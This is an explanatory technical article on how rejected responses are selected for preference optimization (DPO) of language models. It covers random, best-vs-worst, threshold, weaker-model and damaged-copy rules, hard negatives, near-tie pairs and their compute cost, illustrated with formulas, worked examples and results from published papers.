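# How rejected responses are chosen in preference optimization of language models: random draws, heuristics and their limits

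## What does a rejected response do in preference training?

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training, usually a late one. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response (the chosen response) relative to the worse one (the rejected response, or negative). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the DPO method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to replace a longer procedure based on reinforcement learning. It is now among the most common ways to train on preference pairs.

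### The order of work

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers then train it to reproduce good answers to prompts, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training usually comes next. For each prompt, developers collect several responses, score them, and pick two to form a pair. They then train the model on these pairs.

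In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) followed these steps with Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took the pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models and GPT-4's ratings of them. For each prompt, they used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three.

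In a newer recipe, the model being trained writes the candidate responses itself. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which samples several responses per prompt, often five, and uses a reward model (a separate network that scores responses) to pick the best and the worst. Responses from the model being trained, or from a recent copy of it, are called on-policy because "policy" is the field's word for that model.

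The order of training stages varies between models. *WildTrace* (2026) describes DPO as typically following SFT. The open models Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). For *Limite 1B* (2026), the developers ran DPO directly after distillation from a teacher model and did more SFT later. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) models get DPO after SFT in their instruction-following version and after reinforcement learning in their reasoning version. Mistral also runs DPO "online", meaning that the current policy generates two responses to each prompt during training and a reward model ranks them.

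### From preferences to a loss

DPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly. The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of one gives 0.73 and a difference of three gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

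The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward model to the pairs under this formula. It then searches for a policy π that earns high reward without straying far from the reference model π₀, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after SFT. A constant β sets the price of straying. This search has an exact solution on paper:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

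Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Rafailov and colleagues got round the problem by solving for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Z term depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference. What remains is the implicit reward, which any policy defines for any response:

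h(y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The implicit margin is m = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻), and the DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(m).

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The formula no longer includes a separate reward model, though most current pipelines still use one to build the pairs.

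### Reading the gradient

The gradient shows what a training step does with each response. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin depends on the model's parameters only through the policy, since the reference model stays frozen, so its gradient is β[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]. Multiplying the two gives

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, which cancels the leading minus sign. The y⁺ term then raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and the y⁻ term lowers that of the rejected response. The factor σ(−m) multiplies both terms, and it is close to one when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin.

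With β = 0.1, the value used in Zephyr, the margin is 2 and the weight is 0.12 if training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowered that of the rejected one by 10. If the changes are reversed, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

"Ranking the pair correctly" here means that training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The margin measures this change from the reference model, not which response is more probable. Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one at −80, and training moves them to −115 and −85. The margin is now 1 and the weight has fallen to 0.27, as if the model had mostly learned the pair, but the policy still gives the rejected response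 a far higher probability.

At the first training step, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so every ratio π/π₀ equals one and every implicit reward and margin is zero. Since σ(0) = 0.5, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whether its rejected response is gibberish or a near-perfect answer. The reward model's scores don't appear in the formula, so the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores doesn't affect the weight either. At this step, two pairs that share a prompt and a chosen response can differ only in ∇log π(y⁻|x), which determines which parameters the rejected response affects and how strongly. The weights diverge later, as the policy learns some pairs faster than others.

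The equal starting weights come from the hard labels in standard DPO, and developers can change them by changing the loss. For Ministral 3, Mistral replaced the hard labels with the reward model's probability p that a response is the better one, and trained toward each response in proportion to its probability. In a plain loss of this form, the starting weight is p − 0.5, so a pair the reward model rates as evenly matched initially has no effect on training.

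### How experiments measure the result

Most comparisons of ways to pick rejected responses rely on three benchmarks in which a language model grades open-ended answers.

In AlpacaEval 2, the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length distorts the win rate. The baseline model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The paper's correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. With this correction, the same two prompts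 gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The length-controlled win rate also tracked human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, more closely than the raw one (a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.94).

Length-controlled win rates don't fully correct for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the instructions about length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. If a selection rule tends to reject short responses, the policy learns to write longer ones, and some of the resulting gain may come from the judge's preference for length.

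*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. A Bradley–Terry fit then turns the verdicts into scores.

MT-Bench is the smallest of the three benchmarks, with 80 questions and a follow-up to each, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding. GPT-4 usually grades the answers from 1 to 10. MT-Bench is also the least effective at separating models. Using 20 leading models, Li and colleagues measured the share of model pairs that had non-overlapping confidence intervals on each benchmark: 22.6% on MT-Bench, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto.

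*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But when it judged two very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases. It also accepted wrong answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials, or 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. These figures are for 2023 models, though many experiments on rejected responses used judges from the same family.

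### Why good responses alone are not enough

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the chosen responses would be simpler, but its loss contains no term for bad answers. Raising the probability of one response must lower the total probability of all the others, but not necessarily that of the bad ones. A bad answer shares most of its topic, vocabulary and format with a good answer to the same prompt, so training on the good one can raise the probability of both. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from a set of human-labelled dialogues and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Both rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

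A toy experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows what the second response adds. The goal was to maximise the number of bold section headings in an answer. The starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 on average.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
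| SFT | 9 | none used | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | none used | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered its heading count towards three. Training it with DPO on pairs of the same kind of response and a slightly worse one raised the count to 81, far beyond anything in the data. The rejected response determined the direction of the change, and DPO moved the model well past the preferred example in that direction. By the end, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading, which is a reason for caution about the method.

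On ordinary benchmarks the effect is much smaller but goes in the same direction. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks, on pairs of responses from weaker models. SFT on the chosen responses cut the average to 56.1, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 64.5. Part of the 8.4-point difference may come from DPO's tie to the reference model, which plain fine-tuning lacks. A second experiment used DPO in both conditions. Training the model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller sibling raised the average to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed and the loss unchanged lowered it to 63.2, so the direction of these small changes depended on which response was labeled as chosen.

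Stronger data can have the same problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning traces from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, made its model worse. The same kind of trace became useful again when paired with a poorer response.

In Tunstall and colleagues' comparison on Zephyr, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench after one round of SFT. A second round, on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses, lowered the score to 6.19, while DPO in place of that second round raised it to 7.00. MT-Bench is coarse, so the exact sizes of these changes deserve little weight. On the original AlpacaEval, which uses an older baseline, DPO's gain over the first round (86.07% against 85.65%) was well within the error bars, while the second round of SFT lowered the score by seven points. A rejected response adds to imitation but cannot replace it. DPO without any SFT gave the worst result, 4.76 on MT-Bench, because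 the model never properly learned the chat format.

### Why the choice is open

In the original outline of DPO, the model writes two responses, a person prefers one, and the other is the rejected response. With more candidates, such as the four in UltraFeedback or five sampled from the policy, three or four remain after the best is taken, so choosing the rejected response requires a rule.

Training uses only one or a few rejected responses per prompt, a tiny sample of the possible ones. The Ministral 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, so the number of possible 100-token responses has more than 500 digits. Nearly all of these are noise, but even the fluent answers that are wrong, evasive, padded or rude are too numerous to count.

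The loss can directly address only responses that appear in the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a response unchanged if that response could never appear in the pairs. This cannot hold literally for a neural network, because all responses share the same parameters. The model that went from 5.9 headings to 81, after training on answers with two or three, was generalising to answers it had never seen. The theorem is better read as describing which responses receive a direct training signal. The policy extrapolates everything else it learns about bad answers from the few it was shown, so it matters whether the rule picks a random leftover, the lowest-scored response, a weaker model's attempt or a response that is hard to tell from the chosen one.

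## How are rejected responses usually chosen?

Suppose the policy has written five answers, A to E, to one prompt, and a reward model has scored them. Training is about half done, so the implicit rewards have moved away from zero. A has the highest score, so it becomes the chosen response. The last two columns compare the other answers with A.

| Candidate | Reward-model score | Implicit reward | Score gap to A | Implicit margin with A chosen |
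| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 0.2 | | |
| B | 8 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 6 | 0.9 | 3 | −0.7 |
| D | 5 | −0.5 | 4 | 0.7 |
| E | 1 | −3 | 8 | 3.2 |

A random draw picks B, C, D or E with equal probability. Best-vs-worst picks E. Choosing the response with the score closest to A's gives B, and choosing the one the policy is currently most likely to generate gives C. Developers can also take the rejected response from a weaker model or make one by damaging a copy of A.

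### A random leftover

The random rule, which *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls best-vs-random, needs several candidates per prompt and a score for each. It uses the scores only to pick the best candidate as the chosen response, then draws the rejected response at random from the rest.

The best-known use of this rule is Zephyr, from 2023. Tunstall and colleagues drew the rejected UltraFeedback response at random, rather than taking the lowest-rated one, to add diversity and make the DPO objective "more challenging". With the five candidates, for example, best-vs-worst always gives a score gap of 8, while the random draw gives 1, 3, 4 or 8, with an average of 4. Over many prompts, the rejected responses include decent and mediocre answers as well as terrible ones.

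The Zephyr paper describes the rejected response once as a random lower-scoring response and once as a random one of the three left after the chosen response is removed. These descriptions differ if two responses tie for the top GPT-4 rating, because only the second allows the rejected response to have the same rating as the chosen one.

The Zephyr team, Hugging Face's H4 group, published its pairs as a dataset now known as UltraFeedback Binarized, because it reduces each set of four rated responses to one chosen and one rejected. It is still in regular use. *PLC-DPO* (August 2026) uses it as the main training set and keeps its labels unchanged. *LSC-DPO* (October 2026) trains Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on it. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026) uses all 61,135 pairs, 60,000 for training and the rest for validation, but only as a second dataset alongside a newer one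 from the Olmo 3 project.

Hugging Face drew the rejected responses once, in 2023, and everyone who downloads the pairs gets the same ones, so for these papers the choice is no longer random in any practical sense. A paper that compares two loss functions on this dataset therefore compares them under best-vs-random selection, on responses from 2023 models, even if the paper is not about how rejected responses are chosen.

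*Tulu 3* (2024) kept the rule but updated nearly every other step. For each prompt, the developers sampled four models from a pool and had GPT-4o rate their responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating became the chosen one. The rejected one was drawn at random from those with a lower mean, so the two never had the same mean. For some prompts, one of the responses came from the Tülu model. The final mix had 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model.

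### The lowest-scored candidate

Best-vs-worst needs the same candidates and scores as the random rule, but it also uses the scores to choose the rejected response, which is the one with the lowest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so if the reward model gave A to E scores of 90, 89, 88, 87 and 86, best-vs-worst would still pair A with E. The usual argument for the rule is that the further apart two responses are, the surer one can be that the label is right and that the pair shows a real difference in quality.

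*Olmo 3* adopted the rule for this reason. Its developers first tried to update the judged pairs used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models in the pool. They suspected that most of these models had become so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. To lower the quality of the rejected responses, they included responses from weaker models among every prompt's candidates and rejected the worst-rated candidate instead of a random one.

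With only two candidates, best-vs-random and best-vs-worst are the same rule, since only one response is left to reject once the best is chosen. Developers can still control how different the two candidates are. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, a how-to page for its Nemotron models, has one model answer each prompt twice, at temperatures of 0.9 and 0.3. (Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token.) A third call to the same model then judges which answer is more helpful and correct. If many comparisons end in ties, the page suggests widening the gap between the temperatures, although its example output format allows only A or B as a verdict.

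### Every pair with a large enough gap

Nothing obliges developers to take just one pair per prompt. Khaki and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model, which gives 120 possible pairs, and kept each pair for which

σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ) > η,

where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the better and worse answers. The constant τ sets the scale of the gap, and η is the threshold. They wanted more pairs from the same prompts, and wanted all of them to show a clear contrast.

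With τ = 1 and η = 0.9, a pair of answers from the example passes if its score gap is more than about 2.2. Seven of the ten pairs do: A over C, D and E; B over D and E; C over E; and D over E. The same answer can now be rejected in one pair and chosen in another, as D is when paired with A or B and then with E, so training pushes the policy both away from D and towards it. Unlike best-vs-worst, this rule also depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores were 90 to 86, only the pairs with gaps of 3 or 4 would pass, and a prompt whose answers all scored within two points of each other would contribute no pairs. Developers who change the reward model will probably have to retune the threshold.

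A version for models that handle images and text adds several conditions. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, score each answer against a checklist written for that particular image and question. The chosen response must get full marks on every essential item, except that it may get partial credit on one. The rejected response must fail an essential item outright or get partial credit on at least two. The gap between their total scores must also exceed a minimum. From the remaining pairs, the method takes the four with the largest gaps, but no answer may appear more than twice. Without that cap, most of the training signal for the prompt in the five-candidate example would concern one terrible answer, because the three pairs with the largest gaps are A–E, B–E and C–E.

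*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard threshold with random selection. It keeps a pair with gap Δ with probability exp((Δ − Δmax)/b), where Δmax is the largest gap for that prompt and b is a constant. With b = 2, it always keeps the A–E pair, and keeps B–E 61% of the time, A–D 14% and A–B 3%. Occasionally keeping pairs with small gaps preserves some variety in the data. In its scoring, an answer earns a point for the correct call to a tool, such as a product search, and loses some for lengthy reasoning, with a heavier penalty on prompts the model usually gets right. A rejected response may therefore be correct but long-winded.

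Another option is to keep every pair and weight each one by the gap between its two responses' scores. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model, with as few as 125 million parameters, on human preferences and use it to score both responses in each pair. The higher-scored one becomes the chosen response. They multiply the pair's loss by 2σ(Δ) − 1, where Δ is the score gap. This weight is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and almost exactly 1 for a gap of 8. Unlike the weight already in the DPO gradient, it stays fixed during training.

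### The output of a smaller model

All the rules so far require scoring the candidates, which can be expensive. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000. They instead assume that a larger model usually answers better than a smaller one from the same family, so they use the larger model's response as the chosen one and the smaller model's as the rejected one, without scoring either.

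*Olmo 3* uses this rule for its reasoning models, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones for 200,000 prompts. Its developers chose the rule partly because a judged pipeline needs candidates from a variety of models, and few open models wrote out their reasoning at the time. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those that mentioned other developers' models, but left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought an incorrect one might provide a useful contrast.

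Hugging Face chose rejected responses in two ways for *SmolLM3* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written-out reasoning. For answers without reasoning, its developers reused the Tülu 3 pairs, in which the rejected response was drawn at random. For answers with reasoning, they generated new pairs with the same two Qwen3 models used for Olmo 3. They trained on both kinds of pairs with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO.

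The rule takes little compute, but it ignores the quality of individual responses. If the small model answers an easy question as well as the large one, its answer is still the rejected response, which makes it a false negative. Larger models also tend to write more, so these pairs favour longer responses. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 pairs, one chosen response in five was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the judged pairs, the figure was 538 tokens. For its non-reasoning models, the project limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

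Olmo 3's preference data for those non-reasoning models, about 260,000 pairs, uses different rules in different parts. Some pairs take the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, while others reject the candidate that GPT-4.1 rated lowest. A smaller group consists of multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differ only in the last turn. For these, the stronger and weaker models are sometimes GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

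### The policy's own output against a reference

If a trusted answer already exists, the model being trained can generate the rejected response. *Deep-Reporter* (2026), which trains a model to research and write long illustrated reports, starts from 8,000 human-curated records of this work. The model attempts each task from the same starting point as the record, and its attempt becomes the rejected response with no further check.

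The method needs reference answers and one sample per prompt, and its rejected responses contain errors that the model actually makes. Yu and colleagues see the lack of such errors as a weakness of pairs from other sources, which can differ from what the model would write itself. But the method assumes that the reference is always better, so it could reject any of the five candidates, even A with its score of 9.

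*FinTrace* (2026), on models that look up financial data over many steps, adds the missing check that the reference is better than the policy's attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the two in random order, so that position does not affect the verdict. The paper trains only on pairs in which the reference wins and discards ties and wins for the policy.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) considers two schemes for requests a model should refuse. The first pairs a human-written refusal with the model's own response. In the second, a system prompt (a hidden instruction) gets the model to write the refusal too, and that refusal becomes the chosen response. The developers picked the second, which seems to have the advantage that the paired responses differ in whether the model refuses, and much less in who wrote them. For writing tasks, they scored sampled responses with a reward model, and for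 instructions with exact constraints, they built and labelled the pairs by hand.

A checker can take the place of the reference. *Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether an action in a phone app worked. The method samples several responses to the same input and pairs those that reach the right verdict with those that reach the wrong one. Because only the verdict is checked, a rejected response may contain mostly sound reasoning. An input yields no pair if its samples are all right or all wrong. If several are wrong, the checker alone cannot determine which one to reject.

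### A deliberately damaged copy

When developers know exactly which fault they want to remove from a model's responses, they can add that fault to a good response and use the result as the rejected response. This requires a model or program that can add the fault reliably, and ideally a way to check that nothing else has changed.

*From Proof to Program* (2025) deals with models that run code while solving math problems and then rely on its output instead of giving an argument. GPT-4.1, the model being trained, also produced the rejected responses. It rewrote the two longest passages of explanation after a code block, making two versions of each that skipped steps or relied on the code. The researchers kept only rewrites that preserved the intermediate and final results, so both responses in every pair reach the correct answer. A rule based on correct answers could not produce such a pair,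 and a reward model that depends mostly on the final answer might score the two equally.

Tülu 3 includes nearly 20,000 pairs built in a related way, by altering the prompt. GPT-4o took a prompt with several constraints and relaxed one of them, such as a length limit. A response to the relaxed prompt then became the rejected response to the original prompt. This response may be fluent and helpful, but it breaks one of the user's constraints.

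Damaging a copy of a good response also puts the error in a known place. *HII-DPO* (2026), which studies models that describe objects missing from an image, points out that a full-length rejected response usually still contains a good deal of correct text, which DPO makes less likely along with the error. The method uses an object detector to find sentences that mention absent objects in the model's own descriptions, rather than in copies with planted errors. It then trains on minimal pairs that focus on those sentences.

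### Three meanings of "hard negative"

Papers on preference training often recommend or warn against hard negatives. The term comes from older work on classifiers and search, where it means a wrong item that a system easily mistakes for a right one. For rejected responses, it has at least three meanings, and each applies to a different answer in the example.

A rejected response can be hard because its score is close to that of the chosen one, as when response B scores 8 and the chosen response A scores 9. Developers need only the reward model's scores to find such a response, and they can do this once, before training. However, the label may be wrong, because reward models make errors and a slightly different one might have scored B above A.

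A rejected response can also be hard because it is **favoured by the policy**, as C is. C's implicit reward of 0.9 is the highest of the five, so training has raised its probability more than that of any other answer, including A, and the implicit margin of the A–C pair is −0.7. The reward model puts C three points below A. If its scores are roughly right, C is a real mistake that the policy is learning, which makes it very different from B. Finding such a response also takes more computation, because the policy and the reference model must both process every candidate, and the implicit rewards change during training. At the first step all five are zero, so the method cannot distinguish between the candidates.

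Some papers instead call a rejected response hard if the policy gives it a high raw probability. By that standard, almost any response the policy writes is fairly hard, even if training has made it less probable than it was under the reference model.

The third possibility is that the rejected response is **close in wording** to the chosen one. The scores and implicit rewards in the table don't measure wording, so suppose that D repeats A almost word for word but gets one crucial figure wrong. The reward model penalizes the error and gives D a 5. The policy also separates the two responses fairly well already, with a positive margin of 0.7. D is hard only in the sense that a reader could easily miss the difference. The rewritten math solutions in *From Proof to Program* are hard negatives of this kind.

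One response can be hard in more than one of these ways, as B is, since the policy mildly favours it too. But responses are hard in one sense and not another often enough to cause confusion. Tunstall and colleagues called their random draw more challenging because it doesn't always take the lowest-scoring response, so they meant closeness in score. Khaki and colleagues use the same word to describe a fault, warning that a random draw that happens to hit a good response can make training "challenging and noisy". Both are talking about answers like B. A method that seeks out answers like C may also be described as using hard negatives, but neither remark is much evidence of whether it will work.

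## When does a pair cost compute but teach little?

To train on a pair, developers run both responses through the policy and the reference model, then backpropagate through the policy. The compute this takes depends on how long the responses are, not on how much the policy can still learn from them. Developers have already used compute to generate and score every candidate, including the ones they left out.

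### Pairs the policy has already learned

As the implicit margin grows, a pair's weight in the DPO gradient falls from its starting value of 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but the pair still takes the same amount of compute to process. The weights below are for the five-candidate example halfway through training, with A as the chosen response.

| Rejected response | Implicit margin | Gradient weight |
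| --- | --- | --- |
| B | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| C | −0.7 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| E | 3.2 | 0.04 |

Best-vs-worst picks E, and that pair gets a weight of 0.04, while a random draw gets 0.40 on average. E was not necessarily a poor choice at the start, when all four weights were equal. The A–E margin presumably reached 3.2 because training on that pair, or on others like it, worked, and training on it again now wastes compute.

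These weights don't directly set the size of a training step, because most developers use an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, as Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If every gradient became ten times smaller and stayed that way, the steps would end up about as large as before. A pair's influence therefore depends on its weight relative to the rest of its batch. In a batch of 64 pairs, half like A–C and half like A–E, the A–E pairs would take half the compute and contribute about 6% of the total weight. In a batch of only A–E-like pairs, AdamW would scale the small gradients back up, and training would mostly push apart responses that the policy already separates well.

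The constant β also affects how soon a pair's weight shrinks, because it multiplies the implicit margin. Suppose training has widened the gap between two responses' log-probabilities by 50. With β = 0.1 the margin is 5 and the weight 0.007, but with β = 0.01 the margin is 0.5 and the weight 0.38. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used β = 0.01 and found that 3,000 selected pairs improved Llama 3 8B Instruct about as much as the full set of nearly 60,000. But a low β also weakens the tie to the reference model. In other runs with the same value, their models sometimes produced garbled text, and win rates fell by more than ten points. A lower learning rate, or one epoch instead of two, avoided this.

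### Near-ties

A pair whose responses are close in score keeps a high weight, but its label is unreliable. Suppose a judge prefers the better response with probability p. At the first training step, a wrong label pushes the policy as hard as a right one but in the opposite direction, so the average push is 2p − 1 times that from a right label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this factor is 91% for a score gap of 3 but only 10% for a gap of 0.2. A reward model labels the same pair the same way every time, but a small error can reverse a small gap. Pan and colleagues point out that in the limiting case, where the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution, DPO has no learning signal.

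Deng and colleagues show in a simplified model that label noise shrinks the fitted parameters towards zero, and that selecting pairs with large margins counteracts this. They then tested the idea on Reddit summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback. In each run they trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs, chosen by the reward model's score gap, by the implicit margin of a small DPO-trained model, or by both. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the results are win rates in percent.

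| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 at random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| 2,000 with score gaps near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| 2,000 with implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| 2,000 with the largest score gaps | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| 2,000 with the largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| 2,000 with the largest combined margins | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
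| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Near-ties did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons. The difference on UltraFeedback is too large to be chance, but the difference on TL;DR could be, since a win rate near 50% on 400 test prompts has a standard error of 2.5 points. The loss on near-ties also levelled off at a high value during training, so these pairs kept roughly their full weight in each batch even though the policy never learned them. A large gap does not guarantee a useful pair either, since the pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than random ones on TL;DR.

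Whether a pair counts as close depends on the measure. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the reward model's score gaps and the implicit margins. Even best-vs-worst pairs, built from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses under one strong reward model, were often near-ties under another that performed about as well on a standard test.

Responses can also be too close in wording. A language model's probability for a token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so if two responses open with the same 200 tokens, the gradients for those tokens cancel exactly. The policy processes them twice and learns nothing from them. A shared opening is still helpful if the first difference is the error that developers want to remove, because the gradient then comes only from the error and the tokens after it. If the difference is a trivial rephrasing, the pair is nearly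 useless. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), on training models to reframe people's explanations of events, pairs the best candidate with the worst, but drops the pair if the score gap is below 0.5 or the texts overlap almost completely.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for the reverse when human labels are expensive. They want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly using as few labels as possible. Once the model is confident about which response is better, another label adds little, even if the size of the difference is uncertain. Labels are more useful for pairs where the confidence interval for the score difference still includes zero, which tend to be near-ties. The Bradley–Terry model supports this, because the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred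 to the other. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.05 for a score gap of 3.

This is compatible with dropping near-ties from DPO. Zhao and Jun choose which pair to label next and can label the same pair repeatedly until the preference is clear. DPO developers usually train on labels already collected, with one per pair, and the standard loss treats each label as certain.

### Candidates that never reach training

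Making one pair per prompt leaves three of five candidates unused, or 14 of 16. Leftover candidates can go into more pairs, as in the threshold method of Khaki and colleagues, but training then takes more compute.

Deng and colleagues generated five responses to each of 20,000 prompts in about 1.5 hours on four A100 GPUs and scored them in about 2. Training an 8B model for two epochs on the 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs took about 9 hours, also on four A100s. At that rate, two epochs on the 20,000 new pairs would take about 3 hours, less than the roughly 3.5 hours it took to make them.

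Whether to generate more candidates depends on how much they improve the resulting pairs. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyzed this question for reward models trained on pairs whose chosen response is the best of N candidates.

Let F be the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than response y, so F = 0.9 puts y at the 90th percentile. Response y is the best of N candidates when at least one of them is y and none scores higher. If a random candidate is y with probability p, this happens with probability Fᴺ − (F − p)ᴺ, or about N·p·Fᴺ⁻¹ when p is small.

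The paper first considers an idealized version in which the rejected response is an independent draw from the same source. A Bradley–Terry reward model then learns the logarithm of how often a response appears as chosen divided by how often it appears as rejected. For small p, that comes to

(N − 1) · log F + constant.

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N candidates, the learned reward is about

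(N − 1) · log [F / (1 − F)] + constant.

Both formulas increase with F, so the reward model recovers the correct ranking. A response's learned reward depends only on its percentile and N, not on the judge's original scores. The two rules still produce very different rewards. With N = 5, the formulas give these differences between the learned rewards of two responses.

| Responses compared | Rejected at random | Worst rejected |
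| --- | --- | --- |
| 99th and 90th percentile | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 90th and 50th percentile | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| 50th and 10th percentile | 6.4 | 8.8 |

A reward model trained with randomly drawn rejected responses learns mainly to distinguish bad responses from mediocre ones, and hardly distinguishes good from excellent. Using the worst response as the rejected one separates responses widely at both ends of the quality range.

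In practice, both responses come from the same N candidates, so the chosen one always outscores the rejected one. Because the data contain no reversals, a reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between its scores indefinitely. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have an upper limit, the rewards approach those of the idealized versions as N grows. The bound on the mean squared difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) for best-vs-random and exponentially for best-vs-worst.

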